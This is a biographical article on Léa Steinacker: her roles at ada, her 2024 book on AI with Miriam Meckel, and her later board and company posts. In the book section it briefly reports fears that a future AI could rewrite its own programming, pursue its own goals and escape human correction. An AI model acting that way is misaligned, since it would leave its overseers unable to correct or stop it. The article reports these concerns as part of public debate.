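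As Chief Strategy Officer, Steinacker was responsible for strategy, experimental formats and live events, and for evaluating new technologies and business models, much the same work she had done at WirtschaftsWoche. An early biography describes ada as a "journalism-led platform", while a later one, Coursalytics' *Lea Steinacker*, describes it as a "learning initiative". Both list her under the same title, so she held it while the project changed.

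When the limited company was formed in 2020, she became its Chief Innovation Officer. University of St. Gallen's *Dr. Léa Steinacker* (November 2023) lists her as Chief Operations Officer. She may have changed posts in between, or the university may have misread the abbreviation of her title. London Speaker Bureau mentions only the innovation post before she became Executive Chairwoman in February 2024.

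Meckel, who had been chief executive, also became Executive Chairwoman. Tech Europe's *Prof. Dr. Miriam Meckel* gives her that title when she spoke at a conference in May 2025. Steinacker was still Executive Chairwoman then, so the two seem to have shared the post. The title does not show how they divided the work. Nor does it show whether either was legally in charge, because German law gives the management of a GmbH to its managing directors and has no office called executive chair.

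Steinacker left the chair in September 2025, according to the speaker agency. Her own website confirms only that she no longer has the role. Neither source gives a reason, and ada does not seem to have commented publicly. She now runs GaiaLogic, a Swiss AI company, but it is unclear whether that is why she left.

The company was still trading in July 2026, from an address in Düsseldorf, and owned the ada trademark. It is unclear who manages it now, whether Steinacker kept any shares, or whether the Handelsblatt Media Group is still an owner.

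## The 2024 book on AI, recognitions and current posts

Steinacker and Meckel were running ada when they wrote *Alles überall auf einmal* ("Everything everywhere all at once"), an introduction to AI for general readers. Rowohlt published the hardcover on 13 February 2024, according to its page *Everywhere All at Once* (2024). The book is mainly about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video. Steinacker had covered these systems in only one section of her thesis.

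### Why they wrote it

Meckel and Steinacker explain in *Alles überall auf einmal* (2024) that its title comes from the film "Everything Everywhere All at Once". They saw it on a flight to the South by Southwest festival in Texas, just after it had won seven Oscars. Its heroine runs a launderette, faces a tax audit and finds out that she has other lives in parallel worlds, which she has to save. The airline's one-line summary was that a Chinese woman has difficulties with her tax return. Meckel and Steinacker thought this was a good metaphor for how poorly people understood the changes AI was bringing.

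They also had a more practical reason for writing. If only a small elite understands AI, they argue, everyone else will lose track of who or what is making decisions about them. They expect that people will then believe fake news more easily, that statistics will become a pretext for excluding disadvantaged groups, and that people will cede control of their lives to machines and the companies that operate them. Including the companies makes AI a question of power between people, as in Steinacker's thesis.

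The book has a prologue, 13 chapters and an epilogue numbered 42, presumably a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The first three chapters explain language models and the history of AI. The rest cover growth, work, language, disinformation, politics, ethics, intelligence, consciousness and regulation, and the last chapter sketches two possible futures. By the page numbers in the table of contents, language, disinformation and politics take up about 100 pages and growth and work only about 40, which fits Meckel and Steinacker's background in journalism.

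Meckel and Steinacker write as "we", so it is hard to tell who contributed what. The section on code capital at the end of the ethics chapter clearly originated with Steinacker. In its heading, they call code capital a new model of analysis. Rowohlt's hardcover page doesn't help attribute the rest, because the publisher credits Meckel alone with a sentence from the joint prologue.

### Imitation machines

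Meckel and Steinacker call the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 the "iPhone moment" of AI. People had used AI for years without noticing it, in services such as Netflix and Spotify, and now they could talk to it directly. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and 100 million in two months, which they describe as the fastest growth of any application since the invention of the internet. That record had already been broken when the book was published, as Meta's Threads, helped considerably by Instagram, had signed up 100 million people in five days in July 2023. Their larger claim, which does not depend on the record, is that AI has become a general-purpose technology, one that can change nearly every industry, as the computer did. NEXT Conference's *Will AI change everything everywhere all at once?* (2024) takes up this point and predicts that AI will bring more change than the iPhone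 for the same reason.

Steinacker and her co-author say that such a machine imitates. A language model predicts the likely next word, so after "I like to drink coffee with" it will probably produce "milk", because that sentence is so common in its training texts. It can define love without any experience of it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be free and alive, they attributed this to the training data, which may have included many odd conversations from sites like Reddit.

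The book's central thesis is therefore that AI should always support people and make them better at what they do. They write that "enriched intelligence" or "machine usefulness" would have been a better name for AI, and that it remains a tool, however impressive. Working with it takes practice, and people need at least a rough idea of what it is good for.

To show the scale of a model, they imagine an office block with 96 floors, one for each layer of the network, and 100 people on every floor. The staff have to answer 175 billion questions, one for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at a minute per question. They then asked ChatGPT how long this would take. GPT-3.5 gave 0.0264 weeks, or about four and a half hours. GPT-4 gave almost 35 years, which is correct if the staff work around the clock. A later version of GPT-4 assumed eight-hour days and 250 working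 days a year, and gave 152 years.

They conclude that language models have no intuition and cannot really calculate unless their training data happen to contain what they need. This was a sensible warning to new users in early 2024, but it is now badly out of date.

The office block comparison is also slightly misleading. Everyone in an office block works at once, while the layers of a network work one after another, each on the output of the layer before. What a model has learned about coffee and milk is also spread across many parameters, so no single parameter holds the answer to a question. A beginner could come away thinking a language model is a very large encyclopedia, which is close to the misunderstanding the authors want to clear up.

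The chapter then discusses whether a machine can be creative. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in a written conversation. Ada Lovelace had argued a century earlier that a machine could not originate anything because it only did what people told it to do. Turing replied that if a machine can make people believe its work is original, it is hard to say what is missing. Meckel and Steinacker side with Turing, writing that if nobody can tell whether a person or an AI made a text or a picture, the machine's creative power is real for us.

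They overstate Turing's forecast a little by reading it as saying that people would one day be unable to tell a machine from a human at all. He predicted that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, which is still better than guessing. The more serious problem is that the argument suits some subjects better than others. A reader can enjoy a poem without knowing who wrote it, but someone watching a video of a politician mostly needs to know where it came from, and a convincing fake does more damage than a clumsy one.

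### Work, politics and regulation

The authors are hopeful about work. They imagine a personal assistant that does the tedious tasks, leaving people time for the trombone, sourdough or a local charity. They also think AI could raise productivity after decades of stagnation, although they expect the labour market to change radically. The chapter title, a question about whether the 15-hour week is finally coming, alludes to a 1930 prediction by the economist John Maynard Keynes. One section is headed "Enrichment instead of replacement". Another discusses "centaurs", who divide tasks between themselves and the machine, and "cyborgs", who use the machine at almost every step. Both nicknames come from research on office work. A section on bargaining over AI in collective pay agreements is welcome, because whether a more productive employee gets a shorter week or simply more work depends largely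 on who negotiates.

The book also discusses the people whose work goes into AI systems. It cites *Time* magazine's investigation into Kenyan workers whom OpenAI employed for a time, at two dollars an hour, to filter out violent, sexist and racist material. The ethics chapter has a section on the global costs of AI.

Their view of politics is more mixed. They suggest that AI could make political systems more representative and analyse public debate closely enough to give an accurate picture of a society's mood at any moment. This might lead to a more thoughtful conversation, but it might also start a fight over the signals the AI evaluates, because anyone who knew a government was listening this way would have a reason to flood the debate with messages. They expect a "tsunami" of machine-made content in any case. The chapter on disinformation includes a heading on whether the machine or the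 human is doing the manipulating, a question Steinacker has asked in various forms since her columns.

The idea of measuring the public mood is the most questionable of these, because even a perfect reading of online debate would miss the people who do not take part in it. Steinacker had already encountered a bolder version of the idea in the survey on AI that votes on people's behalf. Most respondents in all four countries did not support such AI.

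The authors set out two principles for regulation in the prologue: people must remain central to how value is created, and they must decide their own future. A later chapter compares the EU, the United States and China. Its mildly teasing headings have the EU "sprinting" a long-distance race, the US making rules with innovation in mind, and international efforts resembling exhibition skating. The hardcover appeared a month before the European Parliament passed the AI Act, so this part has probably aged faster than most of the book. The two principles have aged better, but they are so general that almost every AI company would agree with them.

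### Warnings about losing control

Some researchers see large language models as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be better than people at everything and might rewrite its own programming and pursue its own goals. Meckel and Steinacker describe this fear in the first chapter and add that people could end up as collateral damage. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to warn about the new models, as saying that humanity is only a passing phase in the development of intelligence. They keep the tone fairly light, calling the chapter "Abrakadabra" and comparing the destructive side of AI to the killing curse in Harry Potter.

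They return to the subject later, in a section on the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue what people actually want) and another on the atomic bomb as a model for "intelligent non-proliferation".

Their overall message is still reassuring. According to the blurb of the first edition, people need not fear that AI will abolish them, because everything AI does goes back to how people deal with it. This does not follow, because people who build and train a system are responsible for it but may still be unable to correct or stop it, just as an oil company can cause a spill through its own decisions and then fail to contain it. The authors seem aware of the problem. After setting out Lovelace's view that humans make the rules and machines follow them, they ask whether it still holds.

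The blurb for Rowohlt's 2025 paperback of *Alles überall auf einmal* keeps the reassurance but drops the reason for it, perhaps only because the publisher wanted a shorter sentence.

### Sales and reception

The book reached the bestseller lists of *Der Spiegel* and *Manager Magazin*, according to the speaker agency Speakers Associates, which does not give its position or how long it stayed there. The *Manager Magazin* list is more significant because the magazine is written for executives, who are also ada's customers. Rowohlt reports sales of 30,000 copies, a clear success for a German non-fiction book about technology. The book has therefore reached at least ten times as many people as the ada Fellowship.

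A paperback with a new preface on recent developments followed on 17 June 2025. The Korean publisher Hanbit Biz has bought the translation rights. Steinacker lists a 2025 English edition, *Everything Everywhere All At Once*, without naming a publisher. Its subtitle omits the German subtitle's "what we can gain". Rowohlt does not list English rights among those it has sold, so the authors may have published this edition themselves.

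In her review, *Alles überall auf einmal*, for the Berlin newsletter Cee Cee, Nina Trippel called the book a must-read, found it useful even for people who already used ChatGPT, and praised it for concentrating on opportunities "in contrast to typical German angst". The review is a short recommendation for a general audience and does not test the book's arguments. A critic would probably start with the optimism that Trippel liked, because Meckel and Steinacker sold AI training to employers while telling readers that they needed to learn to work with AI. This gave them a commercial interest in readers who were neither complacent about AI nor too frightened to use it. That interest does not make their advice wrong, and in the prologue they write frankly about possible harm, including a twilight of democracy.

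### What Steinacker has said since

Steinacker's public appearances since the book have mostly been about how organisations should use AI. On 27 May 2025 she and Meckel gave a half-hour talk, "Humanity, AI and the Future of Europe". Tech Europe filed it under technological sovereignty, the question of how far Europe should depend on foreign technology. The book's chapter on regulation treats Europe mainly as a maker of rules.

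Her solo lectures are closer to ada's business. The agency Leading Minds offers her talks on AI skills as a "productivity accelerator", on practical uses of AI for traditional companies and on ethical AI under European regulation. The subjects on her website include jobs, decision-making, training and the practices needed to deploy AI responsibly and fairly. She seems to use governance to mean mostly how an organisation manages AI internally, including who checks a system, who answers for it and whether the staff understand it.

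The advertised subjects do not include loss of control. She may still regard it as a distant problem, or companies may not book speakers on it. The lectures and the joint talk appear to cover a narrower selection of the book's subjects rather than break with it.

London Speaker Bureau makes a stronger claim on her behalf, that researchers and developers can guarantee the responsible use of AI by paying more attention to society. Her case study of the Capitol riot website gives a reason to doubt this, since careful development makes misuse less likely but cannot rule it out.

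### Honours

Steinacker received two honours in 2018, the year she turned 29. *Medium Magazin*, a German trade magazine for journalists, named her one of its "Top 30 bis 30", a list of thirty promising journalists aged up to 30. Forbes put her on its "30 Under 30" list for the European media industry.

Her other recognitions are harder to date. Steinacker is a Young Leader of Atlantik-Brücke, an association that promotes ties between Germany and the United States, and a "Thought Leader" of the consulting firm BCG. Her speaker profile for the St. Gallen Symposium, an annual conference at the university, lists both and still gives her title as ada's Chief Innovation Officer, so she probably received them before she became chair in February 2024. According to her website, the symposium also chose her as a Leader of Tomorrow, though its profile of her doesn't mention this.

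The biographies don't explain why these bodies chose Steinacker, but the categories give some idea. Steinacker was a young journalist and media manager when the two lists came out in 2018, four years before the doctorate and six before the book. "Young Leader" and "Leader of Tomorrow" essentially recognise a person's promise. Speaker agencies call Steinacker an "award-winning entrepreneur", but none of the honours they list is clearly a prize for building a company.

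### GaiaLogic

Steinacker is chief executive of GaiaLogic AG, which her website describes only as a Swiss AI company. Its registered office is in Pfäffikon, in the canton of Schwyz. It is unclear what the company makes or who founded it. Simon Hegelich of Munich has been a member with joint signing authority since 2026, according to OnlineInfo.ch's *Hegelich Prof. Dr. Simon* (2026), which draws on the Swiss commercial register. He is probably the political scientist of that name who works on data and social media at the Technical University of Munich.

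She seems to have become chief executive in the second half of 2025 or later. Tech Europe did not mention GaiaLogic when she spoke in May 2025. London Speaker Bureau also left it out of an earlier version of her profile, which introduced her as ada's chair. It added GaiaLogic in a later version, which lists that role as ending in September 2025.

OnlineInfo.ch's *Steinacker Dr. Léa* (2026), printed in June 2026, shows no post at GaiaLogic. This does not settle the matter, because she may have had no registered signing authority there, or the entry may have been incomplete. A search can also easily turn up GaiaLogics AG, with an "s", which is a separate Swiss company with different directors, according to OnlineInfo.ch.

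### Weleda, Ringier and St. Gallen

The same extract dates Steinacker's seat on the board of Weleda AG to 2026, which is wrong or at least misleading. The chairman, Thomas Jorberg, told shareholders in Weleda's *Annual and Sustainability Report 2024* that she joined during 2024 with two other new members. In the German parliament's lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) names her as a board member in September 2025, and the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) still does in June 2026. The date in the extract may refer to a change in the register entry.

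Weleda makes natural cosmetics and anthroposophic medicines, which are based on the spiritual teachings of Rudolf Steiner. Leading Minds mistakenly calls it a food company, which is another small reason to be careful with agency biographies. In 2024 Weleda had 2,214 employees and sales of €456 million, about four-fifths of them from cosmetics. Two shareholders, the General Anthroposophical Society and a clinic in Arlesheim, hold 77.1% of the votes, which limits the board's ability to change the company's course.

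Weleda does not explain why it chose her. One likely reason is her experience with AI and staff training, which would be useful for digitalisation, one of the four aims of the company's growth strategy. The seat differs from most of her earlier work because a board member, unlike an adviser or lecturer, shares legal responsibility for a company's decisions.

She was also on the AI advisory board of Ringier AG, a large Swiss media company. Tech Europe listed this as a current post in May 2025, and London Speaker Bureau still does, but her website lists it as a past post. Her website is the better source for her current posts, though it doesn't give the date she left.

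Steinacker is a lecturer at the University of St. Gallen, where she took her doctorate. Her courses, including "Social and Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence", cover the social, ethical and economic sides of AI as well as its governance. In 2023 the university listed her at its Executive School, which teaches working managers, so at least some of her students there were probably much like ada's participants.

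Her recent research has moved partly to quantum technology. She wrote "How nations narrate quantum policy" with Meckel and three colleagues. The paper, published in the journal *Data & Policy*, compares national quantum strategies using topic modelling, a method that finds recurring themes in large collections of text.
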